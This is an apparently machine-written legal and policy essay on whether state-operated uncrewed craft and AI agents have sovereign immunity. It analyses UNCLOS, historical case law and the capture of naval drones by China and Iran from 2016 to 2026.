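# Should government-operated autonomous systems be immune from foreign interception and inspection?

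## What immunity from interception and inspection means

Under international law, sovereign immunity protects a state and its property from the authority of other states. It developed around warships, ambassadors and armies, so there were always people present who could answer questions. Governments now also use uncrewed craft (ships, submersibles, aircraft and spacecraft) and AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps on computers or networks with little further instruction. Lawyers disagree about whether sovereign immunity covers these systems, and about what another state may do to find out what one of them is doing.

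The United States and Iran had a dispute over this kind of immunity in 2022. Late on 29 August, according to the U.S. Navy (2022), its Fifth Fleet saw a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guard towing a Saildrone Explorer in the Gulf. The Explorer is a small surface craft with cameras, radar and other sensors, and it usually steers itself. An American patrol ship and a helicopter responded, and about four hours later the Iranian crew dropped the line and left. On 1 September an Iranian frigate lifted two more Saildrones out of the Red Sea and held them overnight while two American destroyers stood by. The U.S. Navy got the Saildrones back at eight the next morning.

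The Navy described the first craft as "U.S. government property" in international waters. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, it also insisted that Iran had taken a sovereign "U.S. vessel" and not a "device". The institute reported that Iran considered such craft unsafe in shipping routes. The Navy replied that the Red Sea pair had stayed at least four nautical miles from the nearest traffic lane. Valencia, an outside commentator, questioned the American claim in *US-Iran sea drone dispute highlights vast scope for conflict over unmanned vessels*, writing that calling a drone a warship does not make it one, and found it hard to argue that the craft had immunity at all.

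Each government had an interest that any state would recognise. The owner of a craft wants it to finish its work in waters open to everyone, without asking permission or giving up its design or data. A craft with no crew is easy to seize, so its owner depends more on legal protection than the captain of a destroyer does. The coastal state has no crew to hail to find out whether the craft is measuring water temperature, mapping the seabed for submarines or carrying explosives. The United States shares this second concern. TWZ, a defence news site, reported that the U.S. Coast Guard was looking for ways to deal with underwater drones, which it said malicious actors can use for surveillance, smuggling, sabotage and attack.

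### Craft and software agents

A state-operated autonomous system is a craft or software agent that a government runs and that chooses at least some of its actions without a human directing each one. *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, distinguishes "unmanned", which means only that no one is on board, from "autonomous", which concerns who is in control. A submersible that an operator steers by cable is therefore unmanned but not autonomous. Many craft are steered for part of a voyage and operate autonomously for the rest, and it is hard to tell from outside which is happening.

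The second kind of autonomous system is software. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* describes agents that not only converse but also use outside tools and services, and write and run code. A government can run such an agent from its own capital, or from a rented server abroad, while the agent acts on machines in several other countries. Most of the law discussed below was developed for ships and applies only partly to software.

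### Three protections under one name

"Sovereign immunity" can mean at least three things, and an argument that is sound for one of them may fail for another.

Immunity from suit stops foreign courts from hearing a case against a state. The fullest text on it is the 2004 United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property. LegaCarta's database entry of the same name gives no date for the convention's entry into force, but according to the preamble, states generally accept such immunity as custom, meaning law that arises from their settled practice. The convention covers only courts, which it defines as organs that exercise judicial functions, so the United States could not have relied on it to get its Saildrones back from the crew of an Iranian frigate. It does close one route to inspection, because a court may not fine a foreign state for refusing to produce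 a document. Nor may a court arrest a state's property before judgment unless the state has consented or has set the property aside to meet the claim.

The protection the Navy had in mind is inviolability, which forbids other states to board, search, seize or tamper with state property. It binds sailors and police officers as well as judges. Warships are the plainest case. Under the United Nations' *Convention on the High Seas* (1958), they have "complete immunity from the jurisdiction of any State other than the flag State" (the state whose nationality the ship has). The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) has the same rule. The United States also claims immunity for underwater drones that are exclusively on governmental, non-commercial service. According to Tufts University's *Sovereign Immunity*, the United States reasons that a drone is either an extension of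 the ship or aircraft that launched it or a naval auxiliary itself.

The third protection, the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction, also covers private ships. On the high seas, only the flag state may enforce law aboard them. One of the exceptions matters a good deal for machines. A warship that reasonably suspects a vessel of having no nationality may board it to find out, as Just Security explained in an analysis of the *Marinera*, a ship that the United States seized. The United States apparently claimed that the ship had been stateless since its registration in Guyana lapsed. A drone with no visible flag and nobody to answer the radio would raise the same suspicion. If the drone is a government craft with complete immunity, the warship has no right to board it, but the captain may have no way to know that.

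None of the three makes the owner's conduct lawful. Italian courts had let claimants sue Germany over the acts of its armed forces in the Second World War, and the International Court of Justice found in *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012) that this violated Germany's immunity. The court treated immunity as a procedural matter that settles which court may hear a claim and leaves open whether the acts were legal. *Separate Opinion of Judge Bennouna* added that Germany must assume responsibility for the crimes over which it invoked immunity. That was one judge's opinion, but the general rule is well settled. A state that breaks international law must stop and repair the harm, provided that the injured side can establish attribution, which means showing that the system's behaviour legally counts as that state's act.

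In practice, the injured party may struggle to find a court that can hear the claim. The 2004 convention lifts immunity for claims over death, injury and damage to tangible property, but only if the act took place at least partly in the country where the court sits and the person responsible was there at the time. This covers a careless driver from a foreign embassy but, on a plain reading, not an operator controlling a craft from another continent. Much of the harm that uncrewed craft might do on foreign soil could therefore fall outside the exception.

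### *The Schooner Exchange* and the idea of consent

The usual justification for immunity is sovereign equality, the principle that states are legal equals and so have no authority over one another. The classic application to a ship is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1812 decision in *The Schooner Exchange v. McFaddon and others*. Two Maryland men, John McFaddon and William Greetham, said they owned the *Exchange* and that men acting on Napoleon's orders had taken her on her way to Spain in December 1810. The following July, by the government's account, bad weather drove her into Philadelphia. She was now the *Balaou*, an armed ship under a French officer. McFaddon and Greetham asked the district court to seize her and return her to them. They lost there, won on appeal, and lost again in the Supreme Court. Chief Justice John Marshall held that an American court could not examine whether Napoleon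 had good title to the ship.

Marshall starts from the host nation's jurisdiction in its own territory, which is "exclusive and absolute" in the words of the syllabus that Justia reproduces. Any exemption therefore requires the host's consent, but that consent can be implied. A state that receives a foreign monarch or ambassador, or lets a foreign army march through, must have meant to exempt them from its courts' jurisdiction, because no sovereign would send them on other terms. Marshall thought the same was true of a warship entering a friendly power's open port. Such a ship acts under its sovereign's direct command and on national business, and interfering with it would affect "his power and his dignity".

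Consent of this kind applies only if the two states are at peace, the port is open, and the ship behaves in a friendly manner. The host can also withdraw the exemption if it does so unmistakably. An army that marches in without permission gains no immunity, because its passage is dangerous and its purpose may be fraudulent. Marshall treated visiting warships differently because they brought no comparable danger. It is unclear how he would have treated a submersible that enters a harbour unannounced. Like a visiting warship, it does little damage in passing, but the host has had no more chance to refuse it than to refuse the army.

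The reasoning is also weaker on the open ocean, where no host can consent. The case for immunity there rests on equality and practice. Alexander Dallas, who argued for the ship's release, told the Court that Britain searched private ships for its seamen but disclaimed any right to search warships, even at sea.

### Governmental and commercial activity

Dallas conceded that a sovereign who chose to "become a merchant" submitted to local law. Marshall made a similar allowance for a prince who buys private property abroad. Lawyers now separate governmental acts (*acta jure imperii*), which have immunity, from commercial ones (*acta jure gestionis*), which generally do not. Under the United Nations convention, a ship's immunity depends more on its use than on its ownership. A state that carries freight for hire cannot plead immunity in a dispute over that voyage, but warships, naval auxiliaries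 and other state vessels on government non-commercial service keep theirs. Not every state has accepted the distinction; Czechoslovakia, in a declaration that i-law reproduces, held that government ships on commercial business also had complete immunity on the high seas.

Autonomous craft are hard to classify because those with immunity and those without it may use the same hardware. The U.S. Navy has pointed out that the Saildrone's technology is commercially available. In April 2026, a fisherman hauled ashore a 3.7-metre-long object near Indonesia's Lombok Strait. The Star's *Indonesian fisherman nets surprise catch* (2026) reported that it bore the logo of a large Chinese shipbuilder and a reference to a research institute. These markings could fit a naval sensor, a scientific instrument or a commercial survey tool, and each would have a different legal position. The police checked the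 object for explosives and radioactive material and planned to pass it to a naval base.

### What a foreign state can do to a system

Foreign action against a system ranges from watching it to destroying it. Seven steps cover most of that range, and each has a rough counterpart for software.

| Step | With a craft | With a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Follow it by eye, radar or sonar | Log its traffic and requests |
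| Query | Hail it, or ask the likely owner | Ask the agent or its operator for identification |
| Stop | Block it, divert it or take it in tow | Block or suspend its connection |
| Board | Climb on, or open the casing | Enter the account or machine where it runs |
| Copy data | Read out its storage | Copy its code, memory and logs |
| Keep | Hold the craft | Quarantine the program or hold the server |
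| Disable | Jam, damage or sink it | Delete it or revoke its credentials |

Stopping, keeping and disabling a system are forms of interception. Copying its data is inspection, which is usually done by boarding. The first two steps do not interfere with the system, and immunity does not prevent them.

The steps need not come in order, and some of them merge when there is no crew. A navy can stop a crewed ship, question the master and let it go. Stopping a small drone usually means lifting it out of the water, which puts it in the navy's possession. China did this in 2016 with an American underwater drone, which it returned after what *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017) calls an exchange of diplomatic statements. A drone is often examined when its finder cannot or will not identify an owner. The South China Morning Post reported that local and foreign experts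 had studied five drones recovered by Philippine fishermen, and that one contained a China Telecom SIM card and had collected data on how sound travels underwater.

Iran kept an underwater drone in September 2026. Its Revolutionary Guards displayed the vehicle, which state media identified as a Dive-LD, an American submersible nearly six metres long. *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) reports the Pentagon's response that an underwater drone had malfunctioned and had collected no sensitive data. In December the Guards said they had broken into the controls of a Corsair, an American surface drone, and steered it ashore. The Maritime Executive, in *Iran Claims to Have Captured a Saronic Corsair Sea Drone* (2026), thought a breakdown or a physical capture more likely. American forces had attacked an Iranian naval harbour that July, and armed conflict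 changes what one side may lawfully take from the other.

### The places

A state has the most authority on its land and in its internal waters, such as ports and rivers. Foreign government craft enter these areas with the state's consent. *The Schooner Exchange* concerned a ship in such waters.

The territorial sea reaches up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. It belongs to the coastal state, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, meaning they may cross it without permission if they do nothing that threatens the coastal state's peace or security. American policy is that properly flagged uncrewed craft have this right too, according to Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*.

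In the exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200 nautical miles, the coastal state controls fishing and other resources, while other states keep the freedom to navigate. Each side owes the other "due regard". Fletcher and colleagues point out that UNCLOS does not define this duty.

The high seas begin beyond the exclusive economic zone and, under UNCLOS, are open to all states, coastal or landlocked. No state has sovereignty there, and each ship is under the authority of the state whose flag it flies.

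A state has full sovereignty over the airspace above its land and territorial sea, and foreign aircraft have no right of innocent passage there. A foreign government aircraft needs permission to enter, whether or not it has a pilot. Aircraft of all states may fly over the waters farther out.

No state may claim territory in outer space, but the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in orbit. The 2004 convention does not change whatever immunity space objects and aircraft already have.

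Networks have no equivalent of the high seas, since every server is on some state's territory or aboard its craft. Yet a software agent can act in many of these places within a second, and no treaty gives it a nationality as a flag does for a ship. Just Security finds a tension between the rule that states may not use agents to undermine another state's sovereignty and the rule that international law protects agents carrying out inherently governmental functions.

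## The 2016 seizure of a US Navy glider and later captures

In December 2016 the Chinese navy took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea while the crew of its mother ship watched. The case is a good test of immunity for uncrewed craft because China and the United States were at peace, the waters were open to both, and the United States immediately said the drone was its own.

### The capture off Subic Bay

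The drone was an ocean glider, a small submersible with wings and no propeller. A glider makes itself slightly heavier or lighter than the surrounding water, and its wings turn the sinking and rising into slow forward movement. This one recorded temperature, salinity and the speed of sound in the water. *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016) quotes the Pentagon's description of it as an unclassified system that gathers "military oceanographic data".

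On 15 December the USNS *Bowditch*, an unarmed American survey ship, was trying to recover two gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay, inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone and well outside its territorial sea. A nearby Chinese navy submarine rescue and salvage ship of the Dalang III class lowered a small boat, and the boat's crew picked up one of the gliders before the Americans could. Captain Jeff Davis, a Pentagon spokesman, said the whole incident took place within 500 yards.

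The *Bowditch* radioed the Chinese ship. According to Davis, the Chinese ignored repeated demands to return the glider and said as they sailed off, "We are returning to normal operations."

The next day, the Pentagon's press secretary, Peter Cook, called the glider "a sovereign immune vessel of the United States" and asked China to return it immediately. China's defence ministry announced on 18 December that it would hand the glider over. It did so on 20 December, according to Fravel (2016), in *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone*.

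China never accepted the American description. According to *Uncharted Waters*, an article on the naval strategy site The Navalist, China's defence ministry said the navy had picked up an "unidentified device" to keep navigation safe. In the same statement, the ministry complained about American reconnaissance close to China, demanded an end to it and promised "necessary measures". When a reporter asked whether the drone had been spying, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, suggested asking the US military, according to the notes to *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone*.

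### How lawyers and analysts judged it

In *The Nonexistent Legal Basis for China's Seizure of the U.S. Navy's Drone*, the American law professor Julian Ku (2016) found no plausible legal basis for the seizure, even on assumptions favorable to China. The glider was within 200 nautical miles of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China claims, so China might have said it was in a Chinese exclusive economic zone. An arbitral tribunal had recently held that the shoal is a rock entitled only to a 12-mile territorial sea, but Ku sets that ruling aside for the sake of argument. He also supposes that China may keep foreign military surveillance out of such a zone, which the United States and most other countries deny. Even then, he argues, China could only have warned the *Bowditch* to stop or leave. UNCLOS preserves the immunity of government ships on non-commercial service even in another state's territorial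 sea, so it would certainly have protected the glider farther out.

Ku's argument depends on the glider counting as a ship, which he assumes without defending. Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), who both taught at the US Naval War College, defend this assumption in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea*. They concede that the glider was not a warship, because it had no crew, but they think it had its own immunity as a government craft on non-commercial service, regardless of the status of the ship that launched it. Other lawyers dispute this. If they are right, the American case is much weaker, because China would still have taken another state's property, but the rule that gives government ships complete immunity would not clearly apply.

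Kraska and Pedrozo urged Washington to go beyond protest and warn China that the United States would treat further interference with its survey ships or reconnaissance aircraft as a hostile act, to which American forces could respond in self-defence. If a navy extended that policy to gliders, it could risk sailors' lives over an uncrewed device.

The American lawyers also disagreed about what the glider was doing. Ku doubted that it was conducting military surveillance, because its only function was to gather oceanographic data. He added, however, that the data were for military purposes. Kraska and Pedrozo classed its work as a military activity, a category in which they include collecting marine data for a navy. Their description seems better, and it partly supports China's grievance. Fan Jinfa, a former Chinese destroyer commander quoted by The Navalist, explained that temperature, salinity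 and currents affect how well sonar works and how submarines control their depth. Such measurements can help navies find submarines or hide them. This military value does not give China a right to take the glider, but it explains why the word "unclassified" did not reassure the Chinese navy.

Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, also thought the seizure unlawful. He noted that the glider was well east of the "nine-dash line", which China's maps of the South China Sea show around the area it claims. China's defence ministry spoke only of "related waters" and avoided its usual phrase for waters under Chinese jurisdiction. Fravel concluded that China was not enforcing any maritime rule, even one of its own, and that the act was purely political. A commentary in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, did claim jurisdiction over the area but gave no basis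 for the claim.

Several Chinese writers defended the seizure as lawful. Liu Haiyang of Nanjing University argued that China was carrying out its duties under UNCLOS and the international convention on safety of life at sea. Yu Zhirong, a former deputy commander of a Chinese maritime surveillance fleet, objected that the American phrase "international waters" does not appear in UNCLOS, which uses the term "high seas". He was right about the wording, but it makes little difference because foreign ships also have freedom of navigation in the exclusive economic zone. Outside China, even a Japan Times commentary on why Beijing had acted called the seizure "probably illegal".

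### China's account against the reported facts

China's explanation had three parts: its sailors did not know what the object was, it endangered shipping, and they had to examine it.

The object probably did not stay unidentified for long. The Chinese boat picked it up within 500 yards of the *Bowditch*, a survey ship that was there to recover it. Chinese forces already knew the ship; Yu recalled receiving orders in 2000 to drive it out of the Yellow Sea. Davis said that the glider was "clearly marked", although he did not describe the markings. The Navalist calls the Chinese claim a complete fabrication. That may be slightly too strong for the first few minutes, because Davis described radio calls demanding the glider's return, which suggests that the boat had already taken it. But the first call would have identified the glider, and China kept it for five days. The details of the radio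 exchange come from the American side.

Fan said the glider could have struck a fast ship's bow or damaged its propeller. A small object near the surface can be a hazard to shipping, but that argument is weaker here because the Americans were about to take the glider out of the water themselves. If the Chinese crew had lifted it for safety, they could have handed it to the *Bowditch* straight away.

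Senior Captain Cao Weidong of the Chinese navy's research institute said that the navy had checked the glider and found no explosives. That check was reasonable and might explain a delay of some hours. Yin Zhuo, a retired rear admiral, said that the point was to learn "what has been recorded on it", and added, "Then we decrypt it." Yin was a commentator and did not speak for the navy, so his remarks do not prove that anyone copied the glider's data. They do show that at least one senior officer saw little difference between a safety check and an intelligence operation.

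The defence ministry's explanation that the navy had found an object it could not identify is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's own statement, in which it complained about American reconnaissance.

Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know who ordered the seizure. Fravel thought the quick and fairly calm return suggested that China's top leaders had not approved it. The Navalist saw it as deliberate policy, partly because Cao said the incident had set operating standards for similar events. Qiao Liang, a Chinese air force general, called it a signal to President-elect Donald Trump after his phone call with Taiwan's leader. Fravel's caution seems right, because all these remarks came after the event and officers may well defend an action that their superiors never planned.

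### Captures before and since

The table compares the 2016 case with others in which a state acquired a foreign craft or one that appeared to be foreign.

| Case | Place | Peace or war | Claims | Examination | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran and an American RQ-170 aircraft, 2011 | Iran | Peace | The US president asked for it back | Iran says it copied the design | No |
| China and an American glider, 2016 | Philippine exclusive economic zone | Peace | US: immune vessel. China: unidentified hazard | Check for explosives, according to a Chinese officer; copying of data unknown | After five days |
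| Iran and three American Saildrones, 2022 | Gulf and Red Sea | Peace | US: government property and a US vessel. Iran: hazard to shipping | Unknown | One after about four hours, two the next morning |
| Philippines and five drones with apparent links to China | Off the Philippines | Peace | Owner unconfirmed | Local and foreign experts studied them | None known |
| Indonesia and an object with a Chinese shipbuilder's logo, 2026 | Near the Lombok Strait | Peace | Owner unconfirmed | Police checked for explosives and radioactivity | None known; police planned to pass it to a naval base |
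| Iran and an American Dive-LD, 2026 | Entrance to the Strait of Hormuz | War | Iran: spoils of war. US: no legal claim found | Iran announced that it would reverse-engineer it | No |

Stone and Jeans (2026) recall in *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* that Barack Obama publicly asked Iran to return the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance aircraft. Iran kept the aircraft, later said it had reverse-engineered it (taken it apart to work out the design), and displayed similar-looking drones of its own. The two countries were also at peace in 2011, so peace alone does not ensure that a captured craft is returned. But the RQ-170 was in Iran rather than in shared waters, and it was far more secret than an ocean glider.

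Iran's explanation for taking the first Saildrone in 2022 was close to China's. Iranian news reports said the craft's navigation had failed and it was endangering ships. Valencia, who has a post at a research institute in China, wrote that mariners have a customary duty to remove such hazards, and that the Iranians returned the craft once they learned whose it was. This account is more plausible than China's, since no American ship was beside the Saildrone waiting to pick it up. It also fits the quick release, although the arrival of an American patrol ship may explain that better. Iran's seizure of two more Saildrones within days is harder to explain this way, because by then Iran knew what a Saildrone was and who operated them.

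Valencia also argues in Iran's favor that the first Saildrone may have been in Iran's exclusive economic zone, where he reads UNCLOS as requiring the coastal state's consent before anyone deploys scientific research equipment. This argument would not have helped China, because any consent needed off Subic Bay would have had to come from the Philippines.

The finds in Indonesia and the Philippines were different because fishermen brought the objects in, and there was no seizure and no confirmed owner. To claim immunity for a lost drone, a government has to acknowledge owning it, which it may not want to do if the drone was somewhere embarrassing.

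### The Dive-LD near Hormuz

By September 2026 the United States and Iran had been at war for about six months, and American forces were using underwater drones to help clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. On 8 September Iran's Revolutionary Guards released pictures of a submersible they had captured at the entrance to the strait. Sutton (2026), in *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model*, found that it closely matched the Dive-LD, made by the American company Anduril. Anduril then confirmed that it had lost one in the region, according to TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*. A Dive-LD weighs nearly three tons and can work for about ten days at a time with little human control. Ali and Brock put its price at about $2.5 million.

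The Guards said they obtained the craft through a complex intelligence operation, whereas the Americans said it had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, during a survey of the area. TWZ inferred that American forces had lost track of the craft, because they did not destroy it before or during its recovery. That fits a malfunction but does not rule out Iranian interference, since a jammed or damaged craft might also have gone silent.

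The Pentagon also called the drone "an older model" that carried no classified sonar or radar. "Older" is hard to accept as a description of the Dive-LD. Anduril announced the first delivery to the Navy's underwater drone unit in April 2025, and the Guards also said the craft had reached the American military that year, according to Press TV's *IRGC Navy seizes cutting-edge US unmanned submersible in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster and has reason to make the drone sound new, but Anduril's dates agree with its report. Perhaps the Pentagon meant an early unit or an old set of sensors. Its claim that the drone had collected no sensitive data is harder to check. The Dive-LD is modular and can carry equipment for hunting mines or gathering intelligence, so an outsider cannot tell from the model name what was aboard.

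On 14 September Esmail Baghaei, the spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, said, "It was not confiscated; it was captured as spoils of war", according to Times of Oman's *Iran claims US submarine was 'captured', not 'confiscated'* (2026). The legal difference is that a police force or coastguard confiscates things under its own law, whereas an army at war may take the enemy's military equipment without accusing anyone of an offence.

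In its reply, the Pentagon did not demand the drone's return or mention immunity, though it had done both within a day in 2016. The most likely reason is that a state at war cannot expect its enemy to respect the immunity of its military craft. The United States was also preparing to use the law of war at sea to its own advantage. CBS News' *Trump administration reviving centuries-old prize law* (2026) reported that the Justice Department planned to revive prize law, the old rules on capturing ships in wartime, to take Iranian oil tankers.

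The Guards seem to have seen examining the craft as the main benefit of capturing it. Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026) reported on 22 September that their spokesman, Hossein Mohebbi, had said Iran would begin reverse-engineering it. How much Iran can learn is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* reported that analysts doubted the drone would give Iran a decisive military advantage. TWZ still considered the loss significant because Iran could share the craft with Russia or China.

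On 27 September, the Guards said they had captured a second American submersible in the strait, a smaller craft called a REMUS 600, according to Press TV's *IRGC captures second US underwater drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Mohebbi called it a Mk 18 Mod 2 Kingfish and "an intelligence windfall", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *IRGC spox. says Iran captured American submarine in Hormuz 'hunting ground'*. The Guards said they had given it to experts to extract its data. US Central Command denied the capture and said it had "positive control of all of our operational drone assets", according to Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran claims US underwater drone seizure*. The word "operational" might exclude a craft that had already failed, but the denial may also be true. Either way, a government cannot ask for a craft back while denying that it lost it.

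### Who got their craft back

No court ruled on any of these captures. The United States has not joined UNCLOS, so it could not have taken China to the convention's tribunals. Iran has not joined either. The governments settled the disputes themselves, through protest and negotiation in 2016 and with American warships nearby in 2022.

The United States asserted its ownership and recovered all four craft in those cases, but there are too few cases to tell how much the legal claim to immunity contributed. Other features they shared may also explain the returns. The United States called the glider unclassified and the Saildrone's technology commercially available, so neither China nor Iran gave up anything of great value by returning them. The Americans also knew at once who had them. The craft that Iran kept were a secret aircraft on its own territory and a submersible taken in wartime.

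The claim of immunity did not protect the craft from examination. China had the glider for five days and Iran had two Saildrones overnight, which is long enough to open a casing or copy stored data. Officers on a crewed warship can refuse entry or destroy their papers if another navy stops them, but a drone can do something similar only if its makers have planned for it.

### Building craft that a navy can afford to lose

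There is some evidence that they now do. After the Dive-LD's capture, Anduril told TWZ that the craft was "attritable", meaning that its designers expected some to be lost, and that it was meant to keep people out of the most dangerous underwater work. The Pentagon made a similar point, saying that the drone had no classified sonar. According to Stone and Jeans, analysts said that the craft's software has built-in defences, which suggests that its designers had considered that an enemy might open it up.

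This evidence is limited because Anduril and the Pentagon both spoke after an embarrassing loss, which they had good reason to play down. Tom's Hardware noted that the company markets the Dive-LD as highly reliable, which differs from the military's account of a defective older model. And planning for loss is easier than planning for capture. A drone that sinks in deep water costs its owner $2.5 million, but an enemy that recovers one intact may also learn how it is built, how well it performs and perhaps where it has been.

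## Whether a craft without a crew qualifies for immunity

The Pentagon had a legal reason to call its glider a "vessel" in 2016, because the immunity rules in UNCLOS mostly cover ships. Article 95 gives warships complete immunity on the high seas, as the 1958 convention did. Article 96 extends that immunity to other ships that a state owns or operates and uses only on government non-commercial service. Article 58 applies these rules in the exclusive economic zone too, so far as they are compatible with the special rules for that zone. Such a ship therefore has the same immunity 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay as on the high seas.

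Article 32, which concerns the territorial sea, instead leaves the immunities of warships and other government ships as they were, with a few listed exceptions. This implies that those immunities come from customary law and would exist without the treaty. A craft that fits none of the treaty's categories may therefore still have some protection under custom. The United States has to rely on custom anyway because it is not a party to the treaty.

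A government can claim immunity for an uncrewed craft in several ways. Takeo Imura, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security, notes that a navy may operate such craft as warships, as non-commercial government vessels or as accessories to conventional warships. A government can also argue that the craft is immune simply because it is state property.

### Ships and vessels

UNCLOS uses "ship" and "vessel" interchangeably and defines neither. The main argument against applying either word to an uncrewed craft comes from Article 94, which requires the flag state to put each ship in the charge of a qualified master and officers, with a suitable crew. Schmitt and Goddard's *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) concluded that UNCLOS, read in context, appears to assume that ships have people aboard. *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime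 Drones* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, goes further and reads Article 94 as requiring a crew.

Article 94 of UNCLOS is loosely worded. It requires the crew to be appropriate in qualification and numbers for the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment. A lawyer could argue that the appropriate number for a craft with no cabin is zero, and that a master can be in charge from a desk ashore. Schmitt and Goddard also saw an argument based on the treaty's purpose. States wanted UNCLOS to be a comprehensive set of rules for the sea, and it would be odd if a large vessel fell outside them because nobody was on it. But some states may prefer a narrow definition, because every craft that counts as a ship gains rights of passage through their waters. In 2017 Schmitt and Goddard thought it too early for a firm answer.

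Other treaties do define ships, each for its own purpose. The 1973 convention on pollution from ships covers vessels "of any type whatsoever", including submersibles and floating platforms, because its drafters wanted to limit pollution as widely as possible. The international collision regulations cover craft that people can use for transport on water. Schmitt and Goddard read this as leaving out underwater drones and any craft that cannot carry goods or people. An underwater glider could therefore be a ship under the pollution convention but not under the collision regulations.

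*From technology to law* concludes more confidently that a sea drone can be a vessel whether or not a human controls it, because none of these definitions requires a person on board. This answers the objection about the crew but not the one about transport, since a glider carries only its own instruments.

National authorities have been fairly willing to treat uncrewed craft as ships. Fletcher and colleagues report that the United Kingdom registered 23 as vessels in 2021 alone. In a 2002 case about an uncrewed submersible, a Canadian federal court held that a vessel need not have a crew on board. New Zealand lets owners apply for exemptions from its crewing rules so that they can register such craft. But Fletcher and colleagues found too little agreement among the five countries they studied, which also included Australia and the United States, to support a definition in customary law. The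 five are also close allies with similar naval interests, so their practice is weak evidence of what other states would accept.

### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, accepting that a commercial ship can operate without people aboard. The code defines an autonomous ship as one that can, to some degree, operate independently of human interaction. The master keeps overall responsibility even when not on board, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). This weakens the argument from Article 94, because a ship's master can evidently be elsewhere.

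The code does not apply to warships, naval auxiliaries or other ships that a government owns or operates and uses only on non-commercial service. This exclusion is weak evidence that autonomous naval craft can be ships. The IMO would have no need to exclude them if they could not be, but it may just have been following older practice. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, points out that the code supplements the main convention on safety of life at sea (SOLAS), which also excludes warships.

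Under the code, a commercial ship should carry a safety certificate and a record that describes its intended operations and lists its approved remote control centres. Government craft are excluded from the code and need neither. A foreign captain who meets one at sea therefore cannot expect to find a standard document showing who controls it.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, which are far larger than a glider, but the IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones where practicable. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.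 The committee kept its target and planned to resume work in December 2026. A mandatory code would probably exclude naval craft as well, since the IMO intends to make it part of SOLAS.

### Warships and remote crews

Under Article 29, a warship is a ship of a state's armed forces that carries outward marks of its nationality. A commissioned officer whose name is on the service list must command it, and its crew must be under regular military discipline. These conditions grew out of the effort to separate navies from privateers, the private shipowners governments once licensed to attack enemy trade. In 1856, states agreed to end privateering, and a 1907 Hague convention set out the conditions for turning a merchant ship into a warship.

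A navy can easily own a drone and mark it with an ensign, but whether an officer can command it from a distance is more debatable. *From technology to law* finds nothing in the usual definitions of "command" that requires the commander to be in the same place, so a remote officer could command a drone that he steers or supervises. The article rules this out for a fully autonomous craft, because an AI system cannot hold a commission. That seems too strict, since an officer who sets the mission and its limits arguably commands the craft even while it is out of radio contact.

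The main obstacle to immunity is Article 29's requirement that a warship have a crew. Schmitt and Goddard thought that, on a plain reading of the article, uncrewed craft could not be warships even if they were ships. *From technology to law* agrees and defends the requirement, arguing that the crew separates a warship from a weapon. An armed, uncrewed drone can wait for a target like a mine or drive at one like a torpedo. The paper therefore proposes a rule, borrowed from the law on mines, that an uncrewed drone must become harmless within an hour of its operator losing control.

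The American armed forces take the opposite view in *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, which the U.S. Marine Corps (2022) publishes jointly with the Navy and the Coast Guard. Under the handbook, neither the commander nor the crew has to be on board. The Navy may designate an uncrewed craft a "USS", the title of its warships, if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew operates it "by remote or other means". The 2017 edition called such craft immune but did not provide for this designation, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022). Raul Pedrozo co-wrote both that account and the 2016 defence of the glider's immunity, and he works at the centre that revised the handbook, so the handbook and the 2016 defence are not independent support for the American position.

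The *Newport Manual*, a guide to the law of naval warfare, takes a similar position. In Defense One (2023), its authors wrote that flag states may commission uncrewed warships with immunity, navigation rights and the right to fight. But the 2025 edition, as quoted in *From technology to law*, classes the expendable, explosive-laden drones of the Russia-Ukraine war as weapons. *From technology to law* correctly objects that Article 29 does not mention expendability, but the manual's distinction makes practical sense because a craft built to blow itself up gains little from a warship's status.

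Few other states have taken a clear position. Australia's navy classes remote and autonomous systems as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Ukraine usually describes its Magura attack craft as drones or weapons and does not appear to have registered them as ships. RSIS recommends that states decide case by case, since surface drones range from about one metre to more than 50 metres long. It also warns that a state could deliberately leave its drones unclassified, which would make it harder for another state to justify defensive action against them.

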